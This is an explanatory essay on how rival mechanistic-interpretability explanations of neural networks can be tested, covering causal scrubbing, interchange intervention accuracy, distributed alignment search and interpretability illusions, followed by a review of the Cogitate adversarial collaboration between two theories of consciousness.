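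The researchers had also described the test of the usual account to some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right. This is close to asking an account's proponents for a prediction, although they evidently did not expect their simple account to be complete. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later refined the explanation again, using a related method for testing which paths through a network matter.

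### The advantage of saying less

In the small example, a third team could propose only that the network as a whole checks whether the first or second number is greater than 3. This hypothesis would also score 100%, no matter how A, B and C worked, because it only allows one "yes" input to be replaced with another, or one "no" input with another.

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a similar case. A program compares two positive numbers by checking whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁, but the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ > x₁ passes perfectly. A Redwood author objected to the general conclusion that the method cannot separate hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour, arguing that a hypothesis that a network sorts a list by one algorithm should fail on a network that uses another, if it describes the algorithm's steps as separate nodes.

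An experiment in the same critique supports this reply. The researchers wrote a program that adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and tested all 24 hypotheses about the order. The true order and the one that only swaps x₀ and x₁ both had a scrubbed loss of 0, while shuffled answers had a loss of 68.2. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses. Causal scrubbing can therefore rank rivals that are equally detailed. But it would have unfairly favoured the matrix account of the permutation networks, which left the multiplication step unexplained, over a rival that explained it.

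Adding detail to a hypothesis can also raise its score. In the parentheses network, the team raised the score from 77% to 84% by splitting one head's input into several parts and drawing a separate replacement for each. The parts sometimes contained misleading signs of imbalance, and mixing parts from different sequences diluted these signs. The researchers did not accept the higher score as legitimate, because a hypothesis that lets them replace the parts separately also lets them replace the parts together.

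### False explanations that pass

A hypothesis can be wrong about the network and still recover all the loss, because improvements on some inputs can cancel damage on others. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. The program returns the correct sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last entry. Scrubbing replaces that entry with a random 1 or −1, which makes the error 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers all the loss.

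In a stranger case from Redwood's appendix, a model has to guess a bit that it cannot work out. In easy mode it earns 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard mode it would earn 10 or lose 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy mode but knows the right answer in hard mode. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing can replace a hard input with an easy one for which the model happens to guess the bit that is right for the hard input. The model's average score then rises from 0.25 points to about 2.6, because the replacement supplies the right answer. A gain like this could hide a loss that the same hypothesis causes elsewhere.

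Causal scrubbing has two other weaknesses that matter when comparing rival explanations. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the method cannot show which one a component detects, and if they usually do, mistaking one for the other has little effect on the loss. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats this criticism. Scrubbing can also preserve the loss while changing the outputs. A commenter on the appendix imagined a network that outputs sin(x) on data where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the average error could stay the same.

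One remedy would be to compare the scrubbed outputs with the original ones. The Redwood researchers replied that an explanation would then also have to account for random noise in the network, which may not matter for the behaviour. Someone who wants to know why the network approximates sin(x) can use the distance from sin(x) as the loss. Comparing outputs would not catch every omission either, since a network might compute sin(x) three times and subtract one copy from the sum of the other two. An explanation that includes only one copy would reproduce the output but miss the rest of the mechanism.

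*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) treats a large rise in loss after scrubbing as a sign that the hypothesis is incomplete or incorrect. That seems reasonable, but these examples show that the absence of a rise is much weaker evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

### Letting a critic refine the hypothesis

Redwood proposes catching false hypotheses by letting an adversary add detail to them. The appendix, which credits the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines an operation, join(h₁, h₂), that combines two hypotheses into one that allows a swap of activations only if both do. The adversary looks for the addition that changes the score most. If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

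In the guessing game, a critic would add that the mode matters. The algorithm could then no longer replace hard inputs with easy ones, and the average would fall back to 0.25. In the parentheses network, a critic could insist on replacing the parts of the head's input together, which would lower the score from 84% back to 77%.

But this kind of critic cannot show that the hypothesis about the sum is false. The average error is 2, plus the average inserted entry, minus the average original entry. Causal scrubbing inserts 1 and −1 as often as they occur in the data, so the average error remains 2 whatever further restrictions the critic adds. In the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, researchers considered a harsher test in which the critic picks the worst replacement the hypothesis allows. Always inserting 1 would raise the average error to 3 and lower the score to 75%,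 given a shuffled baseline of 6. One participant pointed out that the worst case might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

The appendix leaves open two problems that matter for a contest between rivals. The first is how to combine hypotheses that divide the network into parts in incompatible ways, as those of rival teams may well do. The second is how to reward detail, for which the appendix suggests a budget on how much a hypothesis may restrict the random replacements, measured by their entropy.

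The small example shows how such a budget would work. A number from 0 to 7 contains 3 bits. Under the vague hypothesis, A, B and C all read the same three numbers, which makes 9 bits. Under the detailed one, A, B and C each read their own three numbers, which makes 27 bits. Both hypotheses score 100%, but the detailed one has passed a harder test. A team could still inflate its total by splitting components into more parts, as happened by accident in the parentheses network.

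### A fairer rule

A contest between two explanations can test only the swaps they disagree about, rather than compare total scores. Both teams would agree on one graph of the network, one set of inputs and one measure of loss. They would list the swaps that only the first explanation allows, and separately those that only the second allows. For each list, they would average the absolute change in loss on individual inputs, so that decreases could not cancel increases. To allow for noise, they would subtract the same average for swaps that both explanations allow.

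| Swaps only the first account allows | Swaps only the second account allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | The evidence favours the first account |
| Harmful | Harmless | The evidence favours the second account |
| Harmless | Harmless | Make both sets of swaps at once. If that does damage, the parts may back each other up. If not, both accounts include something the network does not need |
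| Harmful | Harmful | Both accounts leave out something important |

In the small example, only the hypothesis that A alone matters allows arbitrary changes to B, and these often change the answer. Only its rival allows D's activation to be swapped between (6, 1, 0) and (1, 6, 0), which leaves the answer at "yes", so the rival wins. A vague account has no such advantage under this rule. It loses to a more detailed account if the additional swaps allowed by the detailed one are harmless, and stands if they do damage.

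The rule still requires a common graph, which the Redwood researchers could not always construct. The teams would also need to decide how often to try each swap. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) stresses that a score is an average over a distribution of interventions, and that changing the distribution changes the claim. Ordinary scrubbing scores for two rival hypotheses average over different distributions, because each hypothesis determines its own swaps. In tests that included IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, Asiaee also found that some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported. The paper offers procedures for paired comparisons.

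Nobody appears to have used a rule like this to settle a dispute between two teams. Redwood compared successive hypotheses of its own, and the critique compared hypotheses about programs its authors had written. Another researcher reported scrubbing explanations of small networks for modular addition and permutations. The explanation of modular addition held up well, but the report gave no score for the disputed explanation of the permutation networks.

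*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, was less positive in a later review, writing that it had seen little follow-up, partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but said that the poor scores, including mediocre ones for IOI, had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability within months. One of the method's authors also regretted assuming that they knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%, and suggested checking explanations by their usefulness, for example in producing inputs that make the network fail or in distinguishing between the mechanisms it might be using.

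## How can swapping internal states separate two candidate algorithms?

Causal abstraction, a framework from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023), compares the network's output with the proposed algorithm's, which causal scrubbing does not do. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and assign every variable to a site in the network, such as a neuron or a direction in one layer's activations. They run both the algorithm and the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Then they run both on the base again, but replace one variable in the algorithm, and the activation at its site in the network, with their values from the source run. If the site plays the same role as the variable, the two outputs should match.

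### Adding three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose two teams agree that such a network stores an intermediate sum at a certain site, but disagree about which sum it is. In account A, the site stores x + y and the network then adds z, while in account B, the site stores y + z and the network then adds x. Both accounts predict the right total for every input, so ordinary runs cannot separate them.

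Take (1, 2, 3) as the base, for which the network outputs 6, and (4, 5, 7) as the source. Under A, the site holds 4 + 5 = 9 in the source run. After the swap, the network adds the base's z to this and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Under B, the site holds 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the base's x and outputs 13. An output of 6 would mean that the site plays no part, and other outputs would point to accounts that neither team proposed:

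| What the site stores | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| y | 9 | 9 |
| x + y (account A) | 12 | 12 |
| y + z (account B) | 13 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 16 | 15 |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both accounts predict 12, so the test cannot separate them. If x′, y′ and z′ are the source's numbers, A predicts x′ + y′ + z and B predicts x + y′ + z′. These predictions are equal whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount (x′ − x = z′ − z). The teams can check this by hand before testing the network. They need to do so because the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025).

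### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; S ← S(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))]

Here N is the network, A the algorithm, S the site and V the variable. S(s) and V(s) are the values of the site and the variable on the source, and the arrow stands for the swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

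A network can be right on every input and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network with two true-or-false inputs that gets all four cases right. Swapping each of two variables for each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

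A wrong account can still score highly, however. Suppose account B is right about the adding network, and the researchers draw all the numbers at random from 0 to 9. Account A then scores only 6.7%, because the two accounts rarely predict the same sum. But if the network outputs only whether the total is above 13, A scores 61%, because the two predicted sums often fall on the same side of 13. Rival teams should therefore calculate the score on pairs for which their accounts predict different outputs, and report the other pairs separately.

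### Learning where to swap

Researchers often don't know which site to test, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the site. In the simplest case, the site is one direction v of length 1 in a layer's activations. If the activations are h_b on the base and h_s on the source, the swap replaces h_b with

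h_b + [v · (h_s − h_b)] v

This gives the base run the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts v by gradient descent so that the output after the swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs not used for training. For a variable that needs more than one direction, DAS learns several at once.

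Rival accounts can more easily pass the same test when the swap site is learned. An adding network might have a hidden layer that holds (x, y, z) and an output that is their sum. For account A, DAS could find the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. Swapping along it turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), which gives 12, as A predicts. For account B, DAS could find (0, 1, 1)/√2, which turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 5.5, 6.5) and gives 13, as B predicts. Both accounts would score 100% on all inputs, although the network never adds two of its numbers before the last step.

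If the hidden layer held only x + y and z, account B would fail wherever DAS searched, because x and y could not be recovered separately from their sum. An account's failure after a thorough search is therefore evidence against it, but its success does not refute a rival that used a different direction. The two teams need to agree on the site first, or at least search for each account in the same place with the same number of directions.

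### How language models retrieve paired items

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used such swaps to compare three accounts of one behaviour in language models. A model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to answer "What does Tim love?" Earlier papers had supported a positional account, in which the model identifies the fourth pair as the one the question concerns and retrieves the food from it.

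The team added two alternatives. In the lexical account, the model carries the name "Tim" forward and looks for the food paired with it. In the reflexive account, it has already obtained a pointer to the word "tea" and follows that. One reason to consider the reflexive account is that a model of this kind cannot pass information from later words to earlier ones. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model could not have attached "tea" to "Tim", because "Tim" came before "tea", but it could have copied a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea".

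For the source, the team used the sentence "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asked "What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at the last token from this run into the run on the original text. The accounts then predict different answers:

| Account | What the swap carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
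| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | Nothing | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of the models on eight more tasks. Most of the tasks had three items per group instead of two, and the main experiments used 20 groups.

The positional account explained the answers well when the swap pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of the answers of gemma-2-2b-it, the model the team studied most closely. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that position pointed to, as if position gave only a rough location. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms helped explain the answers that position did not. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical one when it asked for the last.

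An answer of "pie" could still mean that the swap had carried over either a pointer or the finished answer. To tell these apart, the team changed the source text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text does not mention. A copied answer would make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not output "cod" when the team made the swap at the usual layer, but it did when they made it one layer later, after retrieval. The later swap also ruled out the possibility that the model never outputs foods missing from the text.

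### What a mixture means for the idea of a winner

The team then combined the three accounts into one formula for the logit of the item in group i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R respectively. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise only one group, by a weight that depends on the group's place in the list.

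They made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and used half of the rest for testing. The score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so 1 is a perfect match. It does not measure how many individual answers the formula gets right. These are the scores for gemma-2-2b-it on a task about musicians, their genres and their instruments:

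| Formula | Asked for first item | Asked for middle item | Asked for last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position and reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Position and lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

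The mixture scores 0.95 on average, while the exact positional account scores 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. This headline comparison is somewhat unfair to the positional account, because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and so scores badly whenever the model is uncertain. It also has no adjustable numbers, whereas the mixture has about 44 for a list of 20 groups. Allowing position to be imprecise raises the positional account's score to between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other mechanisms. But a real gap remains, and each of the three mechanisms is needed for at least one type of question.

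The claim that position is the only mechanism therefore fails, at least for long lists. The earlier evidence for it came mostly from lists of two or three groups, where it still holds, and the papers that tested seven groups already found a weaker fit. Neither the lexical nor the reflexive mechanism replaces position as the sole explanation. For first items, position and the reflexive mechanism together score 0.94, and the lexical mechanism adds almost nothing. For last items, the reflexive mechanism adds little.

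When several mechanisms contribute to a behaviour, asking which account is right is too crude. A test can still refute an account, but each side has to say which inputs its mechanism controls and how strongly. An account that mixes mechanisms must also be refutable. If its supporters can choose new weights for the mechanisms after every experiment, they can fit results that would have refuted a single-mechanism account. Fixing those weights on one task and predicting results on another would be a harder test than predicting the remaining swaps from the same task.

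One team defined all three accounts, so this was not a test between rival groups, and Geiger had also co-written one of the papers that supported the positional account. But the design is close to what an adversarial test needs, because each account, and the absence of any effect, corresponds to a different word.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and some information seems to be stored in other ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers as one example. The paper examines what happens if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, to convert activations into the algorithm's variables.

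They proved that one can then fit any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

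If the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of any variable from them, even if the network never computes it. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Accounts A and B of the adding network would both pass, as would any other way of reaching the total.

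This problem also arises in experiments. Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm for the IOI task to untrained Pythia language models, which have random weights and cannot do the task. The algorithm stores which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, the untrained models reached an IIA of 100%. With a linear map, the largest model they tried came close to 100% only after full training, and its IIA rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

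The proof does not hold if the maps must be linear, so a candidate algorithm can fail the test again. This restriction is justified only if the network stores the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because their scores followed the model's learning, but concede that they cannot give a formal reason for this preference. They also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task itself.

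Another restriction is that the map must work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. This is a good but incomplete reply to the 100% result, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. The test data must therefore differ from the training data in a way that matters for the dispute.

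Researchers comparing rival accounts should give both the same kind of map and the same new inputs, and repeat the fit on an untrained copy of the network. If an account scores as well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained one is no evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism. Several accounts may still pass despite these precautions, as two algorithms did in Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR networks without any elaborate maps.

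### Dormant pathways

A second challenge concerns linear maps too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping along a learned direction can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

hidden layer = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

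The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

Now let x be 1 on the base and 5 on the source, and swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the first two neurons. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first neuron, which does not affect the output, and wrote part of it into the second, which is normally inactive. Yet the result is the same as one would expect if the direction carried x to the output.

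Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Mover Heads which position holds the repeated name. An MLP layer lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. The team used DAS to look for the position signal in this layer, and measured how far a swap between prompts with the names in opposite order reduced the right name's lead:

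| What they swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| Only the part that they cannot read | 0% |

Swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half the lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that later layers cannot read was removed, as the argument about dormant pathways predicts. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations are unreadable, so many directions could combine an unreadable part with a dormant one. Swapping a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, and removing that direction's unreadable part only lowered the reduction to 127.5%.

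The team also suggested why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers where causal tracing does not place it. Swapping along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit, so an edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. The proposed check could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

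Under this definition, whether a direction is illusory depends on the coordinates one starts with. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can rotate the coordinates of the small network's hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one. They respond that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also consider whether the layer in the IOI result contains two genuine signals that cancel out, but find this implausible because they expect to find such a pair in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

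The two sides overlapped, since Geiger co-wrote the reply and is also listed as an author on the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied more generally why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. They proved that when a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the sum is exact. Swapping the whole hidden layer raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. The third neuron and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 each contribute 4, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4.

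Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the training objective largely determines the size of the excess. DAS normally trains a direction to make the expected answer more probable, so training can keep increasing the effect even after it matches the network's own. When they trained DAS to match the effect of a whole-state swap instead, most of the excess disappeared. This gives some support both to Makelov and colleagues' argument that a large effect does not show that the network uses the direction, and to the reply's suspicion that the training was at fault. However, the result concerns the residual stream, and the disputed direction was inside an MLP layer.

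In a test between rivals, the teams can easily check a learned direction by also swapping the whole state at the same site. They can treat any larger effect from the direction as a warning. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as a success had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream, which reduced the right name's lead by 123.6%.

### Ranking methods and choosing explanations

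The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding mechanisms. One track measures how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. In the other, the organisers supply an algorithm, and the method has to find where the network represents one of the algorithm's variables. A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop accepted methods in the same two tracks. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, such benchmarks usually rank methods by how strongly or how often swapping internal states produces the expected output.

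A ranking of this kind compares methods on a fixed algorithm, whereas settling a dispute between explanations requires comparing algorithms under a fixed method. If DAS scores higher than another method at finding x + y, it is better at finding a site that behaves like x + y, but y + z might have scored as high or higher. The higher score may even be misleading, because on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state.

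Rival teams could still use the same tasks and software. They would run one method at one site for both algorithms, with the same number of directions, and score it on pairs for which the algorithms predict different outputs. In the network that merely holds x, y and z, both algorithms would score 100%. This would count as two successes on a benchmark, but the teams would still have to find out whether the network ever adds two of the numbers first.

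## What have adversarial collaborations in consciousness science shown?

Consciousness researchers have run an adversarial collaboration called Cogitate, in which supporters of opposed theories agreed in advance on the experiments and on what each result would mean. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project and lists it as the first in a series of such collaborations. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results. Each theory got some predictions right and failed others that its own supporters had endorsed. The papers on the disputes over neural networks mention no experiment for which rival camps had agreed on their predictions beforehand.

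### The two theories

According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a network linking the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with parietal and sensory areas. The information enters this workspace in a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is the power of a network of neurons to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. IIT's supporters expect phi to be highest in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain, so they predict that conscious experience does not require the prefrontal cortex.

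Phi and the workspace are both hard to test directly, so the project tested the two camps' predictions about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs.

### Agreeing on a test

The project began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, according to the consortium's own history (ARC-COGITATE, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Stanislas Dehaene represented GNWT, while Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. They worked with researchers who favoured neither theory to develop and preregister predictions on which the theories differ. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes five predictions and two experiments. It also states which results would count for or against each theory, and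 which failures would be less conclusive because the methods might be at fault.

The 2025 paper covers the first experiment and three predictions:

| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, and prefrontal activity adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3–0.5 seconds after the image appears and again after it disappears, and is quiet in between |
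| Which areas synchronise with those that respond to faces or objects? | Early visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex, briefly |

On the first question, a theory would pass if researchers could read both an image's category (such as face or object) and its orientation from activity in the theory's preferred brain areas. On the other two, the absence of the predicted pattern would count against the theory. The rules were lenient, since a theory could avoid failure if the pattern appeared for only one feature of the images. The two sides also agreed beforehand that some predictions mattered more than others. They classed the first as non-critical for IIT, because IIT concerns information that exists for the network itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

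### The experiment

The consortium recorded 256 people with three methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI, 120 people) shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, but not when. Magnetoencephalography (MEG, 102 people) measures magnetic fields outside the head, and shows when activity occurs more precisely than where. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which record precisely but only where doctors have placed them. Laboratories at Yale and Nijmegen used fMRI, laboratories at Birmingham and Peking University used MEG, and teams in New York, Boston and Wisconsin recorded from the patients.

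Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two target images. The targets were a face and an object in some blocks and a letter and a made-up letter in others, so each category was relevant to the task only some of the time. This helped to separate the effects of seeing an image from those of doing the task. All the images were easy to see, so a missing effect was harder to attribute to a weak signal.

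For fMRI and MEG, the teams developed their analyses on a third of the data, added them to the preregistration and then ran them on the remaining two thirds. The consortium mostly kept the theorists away from data collection and analysis. However, its history lists Boly as both a proponent of IIT and a principal investigator for the Wisconsin recordings, though it names other people as having recorded and analysed the data there.

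### What each theory got right and wrong

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Using the implanted electrodes, it was right more than 95% of the time with signals from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with signals from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50%. Both theories predicted success in these areas. The direction a face was turned was more of a problem for GNWT. The electrodes revealed it with about 95% accuracy at the back of the brain, but neither they nor fMRI revealed it in the prefrontal cortex. MEG did slightly better than chance there (35% against 33%), but the signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

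Adding prefrontal activity to the program's input did not improve its accuracy. IIT had predicted this, but the result does not distinguish between the two theories, because GNWT also predicts that the prefrontal cortex passes information on without adding to it.

IIT passed the second test. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image, and information about the image's category persisted too. But only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces recorded such sustained activity. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still in view, which is hard to reconcile with IIT. The MEG data supported neither theory on this test.

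GNWT clearly failed the second test. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although 123 responded when an image appeared. The same analysis found such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect them.

Both theories failed the third test on the preregistered measure of whether the rhythms of two areas stay in step across trials. Areas that respond to faces or objects synchronised with early visual areas, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT had predicted. The two areas' responses to the same image could explain most of this synchrony. The electrodes showed no selective synchrony with the prefrontal cortex at the time GNWT had predicted.

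The team then tried a measure based on the strength of the signals instead of their rhythm. This measure showed links between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex at the time GNWT predicted, while the links to early visual areas were again briefer than IIT predicted. This is some support for GNWT, but the analysis was exploratory.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They consider the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT and the missing second burst the most serious challenge to GNWT.

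### How the failures could be explained

IIT's proponents took the results to support their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They acknowledged that the synchrony prediction had failed, but suggested that the electrodes might have missed the effect, since only 12 were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This explanation is reasonable, and denser electrode coverage could test it. Their other suggestion, that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, is less convincing because the low-frequency synchrony the team found ended within 0.75 seconds, and IIT requires sustained synchrony.

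A third objection was that the team had relaxed a rule about which electrodes to include, which critics could argue only because the rule had been preregistered. Ferrante and colleagues answer that including only electrodes active during the task gave similar results.

Defenders of GNWT have fewer ways to explain away the missing second burst, because there were many prefrontal electrodes and they responded strongly when the same images appeared. They could point out that the protocol predicted a second burst only if the person consciously noticed that the image had disappeared, which the task did not ask participants to report. The consortium replies that a blank screen after a face is an obvious change in what someone experiences, so the workspace should have registered it. Defenders could also say that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some contents, such as categories, and not finer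 details. But that would change the theory, and they would need to predict which contents the prefrontal cortex leaves out.

### Were these predictions central to the theories?

Ferrante and colleagues concede that the theorists could respond to the results by revising their claims about brain areas while keeping the mathematical or computational core of their theories. Melloni and colleagues had already called IIT's claim about the back of the brain an "auxiliary prediction". The successful predictions may not be specific to either theory. Other theories also place visual experience at the back of the brain, and some may expect activity there to last as long as the image. The prediction about synchrony is more distinctive of IIT, and it failed.

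The team announced the first results in June 2023, and accounts of the outcome differed. Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023) reported that neither theory was the outright winner. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary from later that year, said that IIT did not win but "its contender certainly did worse".

PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between supporters of different theories as sometimes acrimonious, with a low point in 2023. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had tested predictions that came from some of IIT's supporters but did not follow from the core of the theory.

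I find the label hard to reconcile with the fact that IIT's proponents endorsed a prediction that could fail, and did. But the complaint about the core has some merit. If the predictions do not follow from IIT's core, then neither the successful prediction of lasting activity at the back of the brain nor the failed prediction of synchrony is evidence for or against that core.

Some researchers doubt that any experiment of this kind could have produced a winner. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, thinks that the theories differ too much in their assumptions and aims, and that the available methods are too coarse. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, who conclude that grand theories of consciousness have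 not proved their worth.

In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Cogitate researchers Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts blame the field's impasse on the assumption that conscious experience is a continuous stream. The second Cogitate prediction seems to depend on a similar assumption, that people experience an image for as long as they look at it. An adversarial collaboration is poorly suited to exposing a false assumption that both sides share, because neither side has a reason to test it.

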